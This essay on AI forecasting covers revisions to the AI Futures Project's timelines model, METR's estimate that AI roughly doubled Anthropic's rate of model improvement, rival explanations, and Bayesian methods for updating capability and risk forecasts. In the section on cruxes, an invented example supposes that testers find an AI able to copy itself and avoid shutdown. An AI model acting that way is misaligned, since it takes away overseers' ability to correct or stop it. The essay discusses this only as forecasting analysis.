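The group replaced the model in December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

The next revision, in April 2026, changed the model's parameters but not its structure. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shortened the estimate of the time horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to four (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland). Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon he thought full automation would require from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median forecast for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

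The change in the required horizon is harder to evaluate than the change in the doubling time, because nobody can check the required horizon until AI has automated coding. At four months per doubling, lowering it from three years to one brings the forecast date forward by about six months. A forecaster can therefore adjust the required horizon after each surprise and never find out whether the model's structure is wrong.

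In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledged this weakness, noting that it was unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponded to full automation and that people strongly disagreed about how far growth in the horizon would accelerate. The update therefore switched to relying mainly on coding uplift, or how much AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Its forecasts were only slightly shorter than before. Less than three months later, a new estimate was unexpected under the revised model.

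### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The estimate came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computation, staffing and AI use. They also interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free during the work.

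Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare growth since October 2025 with growth between March 2024 and October 2025. The recent rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that the rate rose from about 15 points a year to about 29.

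Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR gave two possible reasons why this was lower: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but that a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

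METR guessed that about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026 came from AI, but thought other factors had probably contributed when it began in late 2025. Researchers told METR that AI wrote the code for experiments and monitored them, letting the researchers try more ideas. One had previously needed a day or two just to get some ideas running. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

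Outsiders can check only part of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The public report includes the benchmark trend behind the 1.9 but far less support for the 80%.

### A result with a probability below 4%

Lifland, Kokotajlo and their co-authors combined the two figures. If progress is about 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress roughly 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.7 times as fast. Under Kokotajlo's August settings, the most aggressive in the group, the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November 2026 was less than 4%, so the surprise is more than 4.6 bits.

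Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasts a great deal. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029, meaning roughly that an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. By 10 November, the whole group thought one would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down.

One of their methods was to filter the many simulated futures that the existing model produces, each with different parameter values. They kept only those in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. In these futures, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the dates became later, because the remaining futures had slower growth.

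Filtering is Bayesian updating within one model, so if the model's structure is wrong, it can settle on the settings that fit least badly. Fewer than one in 25 simulations under the August settings had reached METR's figure of 1.7, and those that did usually assumed that AI was already good at choosing and interpreting experiments. In the median one, AI matched a typical human researcher at this. If the model underestimates how much AI helps at a given level of skill, a simulation could match METR's figure only by assuming too much skill, and it would then predict the superhuman researcher too early. A simpler extrapolation of this research judgement, with no further speed-up from automation, gave July or September 2027. Extrapolating from employees' own reports of how much AI helps them gave the middle of 2028.

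The forecasters looked for the error in both the model's parameters and its structure, but they called their analysis highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion. One of the sources they most suspect is how the model treats AI that is close to fully automating coding. They also inferred that each extra point on the capabilities index has recently raised AI's usefulness in software research by a larger factor than before. Both ideas concern AI's help before full automation, a subject they had become more cautious about in December 2025.

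The 1.7 is an estimate, though, and much less certain than a benchmark score. METR would not be surprised if the true overall figure were 1.3. In that case, if AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress only 1.24 times as fast. That is barely above the 1.2 the authors used for May, and would be much weaker evidence against their August model.

### Other explanations of the same data

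The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, points out that the industry's speed-up in 2024 was really a speed-up at OpenAI. The rate of improvement of Anthropic's models didn't rise until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. Each company has sped up once, so Anthropic's change could be the benefit of large-scale training for reasoning, arriving a year later than at OpenAI. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to AI agents, which weren't good enough at the time to help much.

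The data could also reflect both a one-off gain and a smaller change in pace. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that the data fit quite well if Anthropic's Mythos model was a jump and the slope afterwards was 1.63 times the earlier slope. METR had argued against a jump alone, but not against this combination.

A third possible cause of the acceleration is an increase in the computation that researchers use for experiments. METR ruled out training computation as the main cause, but Tadepalli (2026) notes in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that it did not rule out experimental computation. He uses a model of Greenblatt's in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × experimental computation^0.45. If experimental computation is twice its trend level, software progress is 2^0.45, or 1.37, times as fast, and overall progress is 1.24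 times as fast. A company whose researchers had become more productive would have good reason to give them more computation. In a later post, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), he calculates that allowing for the extra experimental computation lowers AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half.

Tadepalli also doubts the staff reports that he and Cotra had used to show that AI could account for the whole acceleration. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said that AI made them up to 12 times as fast. Tadepalli had used a more cautious factor of seven, but under the model's assumptions even this implies that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade-off, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues to keep using the latest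 AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies AI made them only 1.3 times as fast. The two companies may differ, and 1.3 could be too low because OpenAI's question compared new AI with older AI rather than with no AI.

Forecasts of what happens next also depend heavily on the model's structure. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the AI Futures Project's model by separating two research skills. One is judging whether a small experiment will work at full scale, which a company can measure and train for. The other is judging whether a better test score means a more useful AI, which is much harder to measure. The adapted model predicts that AI will surpass top experts at virtually every task in June 2027 if both skills improve at the same speed, or in February 2029 if the second improves at a sixth of the speed.

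Naam thinks the group's forecasts have been wrong in the opposite direction. According to data from inside OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either AI 2027 or extrapolations of METR's chart implied. This doesn't directly contradict METR's result, which concerns well-specified tasks. A single forecasting model could predict progress that is too slow on benchmarks and too fast on everyday work. Changing its overall growth rate would then improve one forecast and worsen the other.

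The reaction to METR's report may have been badly calibrated. Tadepalli calls people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the updates but thinks some people have gone too far and many were making changes they should have made months earlier. Someone who had ignored the companies' own accounts of faster research could be very surprised by METR's figures even with a good model, because they hadn't given it the available data.

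New results from Anthropic should help separate the explanations. Its score should keep rising by roughly 29 points a year if it has gone through a single change like OpenAI's, but the yearly gain should increase if AI's contribution is compounding. Publishing how fast the computation used for experiments has grown would help test Tadepalli's explanation sooner, but Anthropic removed the key figures on research inputs from METR's report.

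## How far should a capability forecast move after a surprise?

Once a forecaster has confirmed that a surprise is real and written down more than one explanation for it, they can use probability theory to calculate how far the forecast should move. The answer depends on what each explanation predicted, and people's instincts about it are often wrong.

### Two trends and one result

*What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) reports that METR's time horizon doubled every seven months until the middle of 2024 and every four months after that. Suppose the record time horizon is now five hours, and a forecaster gives the four-month trend a 40% chance of holding and the seven-month trend 60%. In a year, the record should be about 16 hours on the seven-month trend or 40 hours on the four-month trend. It turns out to be 30 hours.

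Bayes' rule is simplest in its odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds on the four-month trend are 40 to 60, or 0.67. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the result is under one hypothesis than under the other. To calculate it, the forecaster has to decide how far uneven releases and measurement errors scatter results around a trend. Suppose the scatter follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.6 doublings. The result is 0.415 doublings below the four-month prediction and 0.871 above the seven-month one, so

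likelihood ratio = exp(−0.415² / (2 × 0.6²)) ÷ exp(−0.871² / (2 × 0.6²)) ≈ 2.26.

The posterior odds are 0.67 × 2.26, or 1.5, so belief in the four-month trend rises from 40% to 60%. After one more year, the four-month trend leads to about 320 hours and the other trend to about 54. The chance of a record above 130 hours by then also rises from about 40% to 60%, and the forecast still has two peaks.

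People who disagree about the trend can still agree on the likelihood ratio, because it doesn't depend on the prior. The same 30-hour result moves a sceptic from 10% to 20% and an enthusiast from 80% to 90%.

How far the forecaster's belief should rise depends heavily on the scatter. It would rise to 95% with a standard deviation of 0.3 doublings, but only to 49% with about 0.9 doublings, the amount implied by the width of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6.

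A result can exceed the seven-month trend's prediction and still be evidence against the four-month trend. A result of about 26 hours, midway between the two predictions on a log scale, would leave the probability of each trend unchanged. A record of 20 hours would beat the seven-month prediction but lower the probability of the four-month trend from 40% to 16%.

The size of the surprise also doesn't determine the size of the update. For this forecaster, 30 hours is unsurprising, at about the 65th percentile, but it changes their belief by 20 points. For someone certain of the seven-month trend, the same result is more surprising, at the 93rd percentile, but under Bayes' rule their belief doesn't change because they gave the alternative a probability of zero.

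### Leaving room for "neither"

Both trends may be wrong. Suppose the forecaster sets aside 10% for "neither" and divides the rest in the same proportions as before, 54% to the seven-month trend and 36% to the four-month trend. The rule can't use "neither" without a probability for each possible result, so the forecaster spreads its probability evenly over the number of doublings, from zero (five hours) to eight (1,280 hours). The table shows how different results would change the forecast.

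| Record after a year | Four-month trend, if "neither" is not an option | Seven-month trend | Four-month trend | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 16% | 82% | 15% | 3% |
| 30 hours | 60% | 38% | 58% | 4% |
| 100 hours | 99.9% | 0.1% | 63% | 37% |
| 200 hours | Over 99.99% | Almost 0% | 1% | 99% |

Including "neither" as a third hypothesis hardly matters for ordinary results, but it changes the conclusion when the record is 200 hours. A forecaster with only two hypotheses becomes almost certain of the four-month trend, even though a record that high had about a 1 in 18,000 chance under that trend. A forecaster who allowed for "neither" concludes that both trends are wrong.

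That conclusion doesn't supply a new forecast, so the forecaster should use a much wider interval until they have worked out what a one-off jump and a shrinking doubling time would each predict.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project make a similar allowance by adjusting their model's results. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Brendan Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of AI automating coding by January 2030 was overconfident, and lowered it to 60%. Eli Lifland also moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes. He had done the same in 2025, when his median for a superhuman coder was 2030 and the model's was December 2028, and he thinks 2030 now looks more accurate. But unknown mistakes can make a forecast either too early or too late, as the group's surprise in November showed.

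### Revisions that a forecaster can see coming

Before a result arrives, a forecaster can list the beliefs they might hold afterwards. The average of those beliefs, weighted by how likely each is, has to equal the present belief. This is conservation of expected evidence:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E).

In the two-trend example, let H be the four-month trend and E a record above 26 hours. The forecaster should give E a 43% chance, and learning only that it happened would raise belief in H to 80%. The other 57% of the time, belief would fall to 10%. The weighted average is 40%, where the forecaster started. Anyone who expects the average to come out higher should raise their belief now, without waiting for the result. (The same applies to people who foresee becoming more worried about AI's dangers.)

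FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) applies this idea to 15 forecasters and groups. Between 2023 and 2025, most moved their dates for human-level AI earlier. During 2025, several moved them later, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved their dates earlier again. The post's author writes that "Good Bayesians shouldn't be able to predict which direction they will update", but admits to having a feeling about which way the next revision will go.

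The shared direction doesn't prove that anyone reasoned badly, since everyone was reacting to the same new models. It would suggest bad reasoning only if they could have predicted the change in January. The rule applies to the average revision, not the most likely direction. In the example, belief in the four-month trend will probably fall, but if it rises, it will rise by more.

The rule applies to probabilities and averages, but AI forecasters mostly publish median dates, which can move even when nothing surprising happens. Suppose someone thinks human-level AI has the same chance of arriving each year, given that it hasn't arrived already, and their median is five years away. If a year passes without it, the median is still five years away, so the date has moved a year later. Medians can also move earlier. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026),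 Ryan Greenblatt points out that just learning that one uncertain factor had taken its median value would have shortened his timelines, because much of their length comes from the chance that one of many factors turns out to be very slow.

### Tests for moving too little or too much

Economists have studied how people revise forecasts for much longer than AI researchers have. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, developed a test that asks whether revisions predict later errors:

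outcome − revised forecast = *a* + *b* × (revised forecast − earlier forecast).

For example, a forecaster raises their forecast of the year-end time horizon from 10 hours to 20, which is one doubling. If the outcome is 40 hours, the forecaster should have moved twice as far. If it is 14 hours, half the move was a mistake. Over many forecasts, a positive *b* indicates under-reaction and a negative *b* over-reaction. If people use their information well, *b* is zero, because otherwise they could improve their forecasts just by looking at their own revisions.

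Coibion and Gorodnichenko found pervasive signs that professional economic forecasters and others take in news too slowly. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, used the same method and found that individuals typically overreact while the consensus under-reacts. Both can be true if each forecaster has seen a different piece of the news. Each may move too far on that piece while the average moves less than all the pieces together would justify. However, Jeff Fuhrer, in a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston paper, finds that individuals under-react significantly too. The economic evidence is therefore a better guide to panel medians than to any one person.

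The strength of the evidence also matters. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. AI forecasters see a lot of weak evidence, such as demonstrations and disappointing product launches. If they behave like the people studied, they overreact to each of these and underreact to a careful measurement that should change their minds.

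Coibion and Gorodnichenko's test needs outcomes, which don't exist yet for human-level AI. We can instead compare each forecast revision with the one before. Revisions that keep going in the same direction suggest that the forecaster is taking several revisions to respond fully to news.

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) presents a test of rational updating that needs only a sequence of probabilities. It defines uncertainty as π(1 − π), where π is the current probability, and movement as the sum of the squared changes in π. On average, a rational forecaster's movement must equal the reduction in uncertainty.

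For instance, someone about to watch two coin tosses gives two heads a 25% chance, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to zero and the movement is 1/16. If it is heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. The average movement is 3/16, equal to the uncertainty that the tosses removed. Someone whose beliefs swing widely without settling will show more movement than reduction in uncertainty.

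Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell, and those whose beliefs moved a lot on one question tended to show the same pattern on others. Prices in a large sports-betting market passed the test after the researchers removed rapid fluctuations that looked like trading noise.

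The test has two limits that matter for AI. Augenblick and Rabin recommend it only when total movement is at least 3, which takes many questions. They also show that it can't work on a sequence of expected values alone. The same change in an expected date may be reasonable or absurd depending on how uncertain the forecaster was, so a published date isn't enough to apply the test. A forecaster who publishes the probability of human-level AI by the end of 2028, and updates it every few months, gives others something to test.

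### How forecasters revised in 2025 and 2026

Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, experts on the LEAP panel barely changed their forecasts of AI's impact by 2040. The experts answered on a scale devised by Nate Silver, on which 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, 8 a technology of the century, like electricity, and 9 a technology of the millennium, like agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of people who took part both times.

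| Group | Mean level, summer 2025 | Mean level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

These changes are small for nine months in which AI beat the panel's forecasts on several benchmarks, but they don't prove that the panel under-reacted, because a better score on a mathematics test is only weak evidence about society in 2040. About 15% of participants rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one, so most of the large changes cancelled out in the averages. We would see roughly this pattern if individuals overreacted and the consensus under-reacted, though two surveys can't establish that. The superforecasters' larger shift halved their distance from the experts, which is what we would expect if both groups were learning from the same evidence. Another rise of similar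 size in the next repeat would strengthen the case for under-reaction.

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved their forecasts much further, and in both directions. The dates up to January 2026 come from the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). They are median forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the group defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

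| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About 1.5 years earlier | About 1.5 years earlier |

Kokotajlo's median moved by more than three years during 2025, far more than one year passing can explain. His reasons included an argument about the gap between benchmarks and real work, a conversation with Greenblatt, and progress somewhat slower than in AI 2027. Lifland's reasons in July were corrections to the group's model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. In November, he was responding to early results from the model that replaced it. Correcting a model is a good reason to change a forecast, but we can't use Bayes' rule to work out how far to move it, because nothing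 new has happened in the world.

The shortening in April 2026 also had mixed causes. Kokotajlo and colleagues cite both new models that continued the fast trend and METR's revised task set, which changed the estimate of past growth. Lifland's median for AI that automates coding moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. FutureSearch, the most conservative contributor to the original forecasts, moved its date for a superhuman coder only from 2032 to 2031, according to its *AI 2027 Update* (2026). It did so partly because events such as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic resembled the scenario. Such events are weak evidence about when AI will reach that level of coding, so a small revision seems right.

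By August, Kokotajlo's median for automated coding was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. These dates aren't quite comparable with April's, because the group had begun to assume in its forecasts that AI would develop as fast as technically feasible, without deliberate slowdown. In November, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts forward again because of METR's estimate for Anthropic.

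Kokotajlo's AGI median moved nine times between 2018 and April 2026, first earlier four times, then later four times, then earlier once. If each move were equally likely to go in either direction, there would be two or fewer reversals about 14% of the time. This is only weak evidence of under-reaction, and some of the early dates are reconstructions. The moves since 2025, later and then earlier, look more like excess movement. We can't tell from the dates alone which description is better.

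### Greenblatt's two revisions

In August 2025 Greenblatt lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. The time horizon had doubled every 135 days that year, faster than the 185 days of 2024 and the long-run figure of about 210. He became more doubtful despite this faster progress because he had thought even faster progress quite possible. He was like the forecaster who sees a record of 20 hours, which is above the slower trend but still evidence against the faster one.

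He lowered his probability for the start of 2033 much less, from 50% to 45%. Steady growth made an early breakthrough less likely, but it also made him more confident that rapid progress would not stall soon after GPT-4.

We can infer from these numbers the likelihood ratios Greenblatt implicitly used. Going from 25% to 15% divides the odds by 1.9, and going from 50% to 45% divides them by 1.2. Both are modest updates for eight months of evidence. A reader asked whether he was reading too much into GPT-5, which OpenAI might have designed to be cheap to run rather than as capable as possible. The objection would be fair against a large update based on one model, but Greenblatt was also using the rest of the year's results.

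By March 2026 he had reversed himself and put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at about 26%, double his earlier odds. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had exceeded his expectations, but he didn't consider that much of an update by itself, because some models will always be larger jumps than others. Then Opus 4.6 exceeded them again. He had also seen AI complete software projects that would take people months or years, as long as the AI could easily check its own work.

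Greenblatt's probability therefore went from 25% to 15% and back to 26%. His movement is 0.10² + 0.11², or 0.022, while his uncertainty rose slightly, from 0.188 to 0.192. In Augenblick and Rabin's test, movement without a gain in certainty is a sign of over-reaction. But the test needs a total movement of at least 3, which would take more than 130 records like his, so his changes may only reflect a year of conflicting evidence.

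### Stating the hypotheses

*Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* argues that most of the benefit of Bayesian updating comes from the work done before the arithmetic. Forecasters need at least one and ideally two specific explanations that cover most of the evidence, and they have to understand each well enough to work out what they would see if it were true. People who say they have "updated" have often skipped this step.

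Greenblatt's biggest admitted error supports the argument. He had expected AI's time horizon on easily checked software tasks to be about four times its horizon on METR's tasks, but by March 2026 it appeared to be about 20 times as long. More careful multiplication wouldn't have helped, because he had misjudged what AI could do when it can test its own work and keep correcting it.

The essay also warns against counting the same evidence twice. A forecaster surprised that one method of steering GPT-4's behaviour worked should not be equally surprised when a closely related method works too. In his review of 2026, Wiblin lists five developments that make AGI seem nearer to him, including useful AI agents arriving about a year early and AI companies' revenue growing faster than almost anyone expected. He leaves out the four-month doubling of the time horizon because he had already expected it,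 and counts AI's poor performance at messy practical work as evidence for later dates. Overall, he moved his AGI forecast earlier by about a year. Sorting the evidence like this is sensible, but companies earned much of the revenue by selling the agents, so those two items together deserve less weight than two independent developments would.

In August, Kokotajlo made three estimates of when AI would automate coding, one based on the time horizon, one on how much AI speeds up programmers, and one on revenue. The dates nearly matched, which made him somewhat more confident. But he had chosen the inputs to all three himself, and his group acknowledged that it might have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views.

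For questions like the time horizon, though, the arithmetic is worth doing, because rival trends predict definite numbers. Without it, few people would guess that a record of 20 hours counts against the four-month trend, or how much a wider error margin shrinks the update. The arithmetic is less useful for AGI dates, since nobody knows how probable today's benchmark scores would be if AGI were going to arrive in 2035. Greenblatt called his own probabilities unstable and said he had moved them noticeably in a week just by thinking more. He still suspected that rounding them to the nearest 5% or 10% would make them slightly worse.

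## How much should a capability surprise change an estimate of risk?

A forecast of when AI will be able to do something dangerous is a capability forecast. A risk forecast also requires an estimate of how likely harm is once AI has that ability, and this estimate may hardly change if the ability arrives earlier than expected.

### Arrival, and harm given arrival

Timing affects both estimates, so it helps to divide the future into periods and add up the risk from each:

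P(harm) = Σ P(arrival in period *i*) × P(harm | arrival in period *i*).

Suppose the ability is carrying out a crippling cyberattack without human help. A forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10% if AI gains this ability by 2030, because defenders would have had little time to build safeguards, and at only 4% if AI gains it between 2031 and 2040. Then AI does much better than expected on a hacking test, and the forecaster revises the estimate of when the ability will arrive. The table ignores harm from arrivals after 2040.

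| Arrival | Probability before | Probability after | Harm given arrival | Risk before | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 30% | 50% | 10% | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| 2031–2040 | 50% | 40% | 4% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Later or never | 20% | 10% | Not counted | – | – |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | 5.0% | 6.6% |

The chance of arrival by 2030 rises by 20 percentage points, but total risk rises by only 1.6 points. Half of the 20 points came from 2031–2040, when the ability would have been dangerous anyway, so moving them earlier adds 0.6 points of risk. The other half came from "later or never" and adds 1 point. The odds of harm are now 1.34 times what they were, which is about 0.4 bits of evidence. A result can therefore be surprising by several bits as a measure of ability while providing only a fraction of a bit of evidence about harm.

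The forecaster didn't change either harm probability. With these fixed, total risk can grow by at most the largest factor by which an arrival probability grew. That factor is 50/30 here, so the risk could have risen from 5% to at most 8.3%, whatever the harm probabilities were. The next table shows results under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Risk before | Risk after |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5.0% | 6.6% |
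| Early and late arrival are equally dangerous (6.25% each) | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Early arrival is far more dangerous (15% against 1%) | 5.0% | 7.9% |
| The surprise also reveals weak safeguards, so harm after early arrival doubles to 20% | 5.0% | 11.6% |
| The forecaster had nearly ruled the ability out (2% by 2030, 8% in 2031–2040) | 0.5% | 6.6% |
| The surprise also shows that AI helps defenders, so harm after early arrival falls to 6% | 5.0% | 4.6% |

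The two large increases come from learning that safeguards are weak and from having nearly ruled the ability out beforehand. In the last row, risk falls even though AI gained the ability sooner than expected. This is plausible for hacking, because defenders can use the same ability to find and fix flaws.

The total also doesn't show the change in timing. The risk from arrivals by 2030 rises by two-thirds, from 3% to 5%, and this increase matters more than the total to anyone who has to build defences in the next few years.

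### Worry that people could have foreseen

People sometimes raise their estimate of risk after a result they had expected. In 2023 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described this pattern in people, himself included, who became much more worried about AI after trying GPT-4. Two years earlier he had estimated a 5% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then. Together, these figures implied that once such AI existed, he would give humanity about a 92% chance of avoiding catastrophe. But when he pictured facing machines that outperformed people at science and strategy, he expected to be much more frightened than that. He soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

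Carlsmith's explanation is that people know about future AI in the abstract but react to it only when they see it up close. Suppose someone is 80% sure that the next major model will be alarmingly capable. They would put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if they saw such a model and at 10% if they saw a weaker one, so their estimate today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. But they find the capable model hard to picture and guess 20% instead of 50%, which lowers today's estimate to 18%. When the model turns out as capable as they expected, their estimate jumps to 50%, mainly because their earlier guess of 20% was too low.

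The forecaster in the cyberattack example can check for the same mistake. According to the table, their risk estimate should be 10% if the ability arrives by 2030. If they expect they would actually estimate 30% at that point, today's estimate should be 0.3 × 30% + 2% = 11%, not 5%.

Under conservation of expected evidence, a forecaster's probability should have at most a 1-in-*x* chance of ever becoming *x* times as high. A sceptic who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% should therefore be at least 90% sure of never reaching 1%. Similarly, a pessimist who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe should see at most a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%, because their probability of no catastrophe would have to rise a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1%.

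A similar rule covers single results. If someone gave a result a probability *q*, seeing it can multiply their estimate of risk by at most 1/*q*. A person who was 80% sure that AI would be this good by now can raise their estimate by at most a quarter. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, so they could multiply theirs by up to 43. How close they should come to that limit depends on how strongly success on Olympiad problems is related to catastrophe.

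People can sometimes predict that they will probably become more worried about a risk. In an example Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace, a boat is heading down a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. One waterfall in ten would kill the passengers, so their risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, they will pass a sign saying so after one mile. They will probably see no sign, and their estimate will then rise to 10%. Similarly, someone who thinks advanced AI is likely but probably safe should expect to become slightly more worried as it approaches. The absence of the sign wouldn't justify raising the estimate to 50%.

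Carlsmith also accepts that a reaction up close can be wrong. Nervous flyers know they will be terrified on the plane, but that's no reason to think today that it will crash. He generally trusts his future self more because he will have seen more by then, but he calls this a judgement call. Few people have a complete set of beliefs about evidence they haven't seen yet. If an old estimate was careless, it is better to correct it immediately than to adjust it slowly for consistency.

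### Accurate forecasters and their views on risk

The people who forecast AI progress best may not agree about its dangers, so a capability surprise may not help us decide whose risk estimates to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants in its 2022 tournament into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

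Short-run accuracy may still be useful for judging risk forecasts. Many of the 38 questions were about energy or weapons, and a larger set of AI questions might reveal a link. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. For now, though, the fact that someone foresaw the 2025 MATH scores is little reason to put more trust in their risk forecasts for 2100.

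### What would change the minds of people who disagree

An adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to find out why they disagree, provides a more direct test. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one on AI's dangers over eight weeks in April and May 2023, with eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven concerned experts. According to the institute, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said their estimates had changed for reasons other than the project's arguments.

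The groups hardly disagreed about arrival. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Dividing one median by another is crude, but it puts the chance of catastrophe given such AI at about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group. Nearly all the disagreement is therefore about harm given arrival. (They did disagree about how soon AI would go much further. The median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.)

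The participants then looked for cruxes, which are questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would, on average, change their forecasts for 2100 the most. An invented example shows how to value a crux. The question in it is whether testers will find by 2030 that an AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown.

| Participant | Chance of "yes" | Risk if "yes" | Risk if "no" | Risk now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
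| Concerned | 60% | 25% | 12.5% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 10% | 1% | 0.02% | 0.12% |

We can value the question by comparing it with an oracle who would reveal whether the catastrophe will happen. If we again measure uncertainty as π(1 − π), the concerned participant's uncertainty is 0.16 now and would average 0.156 after the answer. The oracle would reduce it to zero, so the question is about 2% as informative as the oracle by this measure. In the real study, at least half of the participants in each group had a question that was at least 5% to 10% as informative as an oracle, by the Forecasting Research Institute's own measure.

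Another way is to calculate how much the answer would narrow the gap between the two people, on average. They are now 19.9 percentage points apart. A "no" would reduce the gap to 12.5 points, and a "yes" would widen it to 24. If "yes" has a 35% chance, halfway between their estimates of that chance, the average gap afterwards is 16.5 points, which is 17% smaller. One of the top cruxes in the real study would narrow the gap by only about 5%, or 1.2 points out of 22.7 for the median pair.

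Measuring the change in percentage points understates how much a sceptic might learn. In the example, a "yes" makes the sceptic's estimate eight times as high. The concerned participant's estimate is about 170 times the sceptic's before the "yes" and 25 times the sceptic's after it.

The average gap would not have changed if both people had given "yes" the same probability. Two people who agree about what AI will be able to do can't expect the outcome to settle their argument about danger. This helps explain why progress in many AI abilities, and AI's near-term effects on the economy, were weak cruxes. The concerned group's best questions were about alignment, or making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI seeking power in harmful ways.

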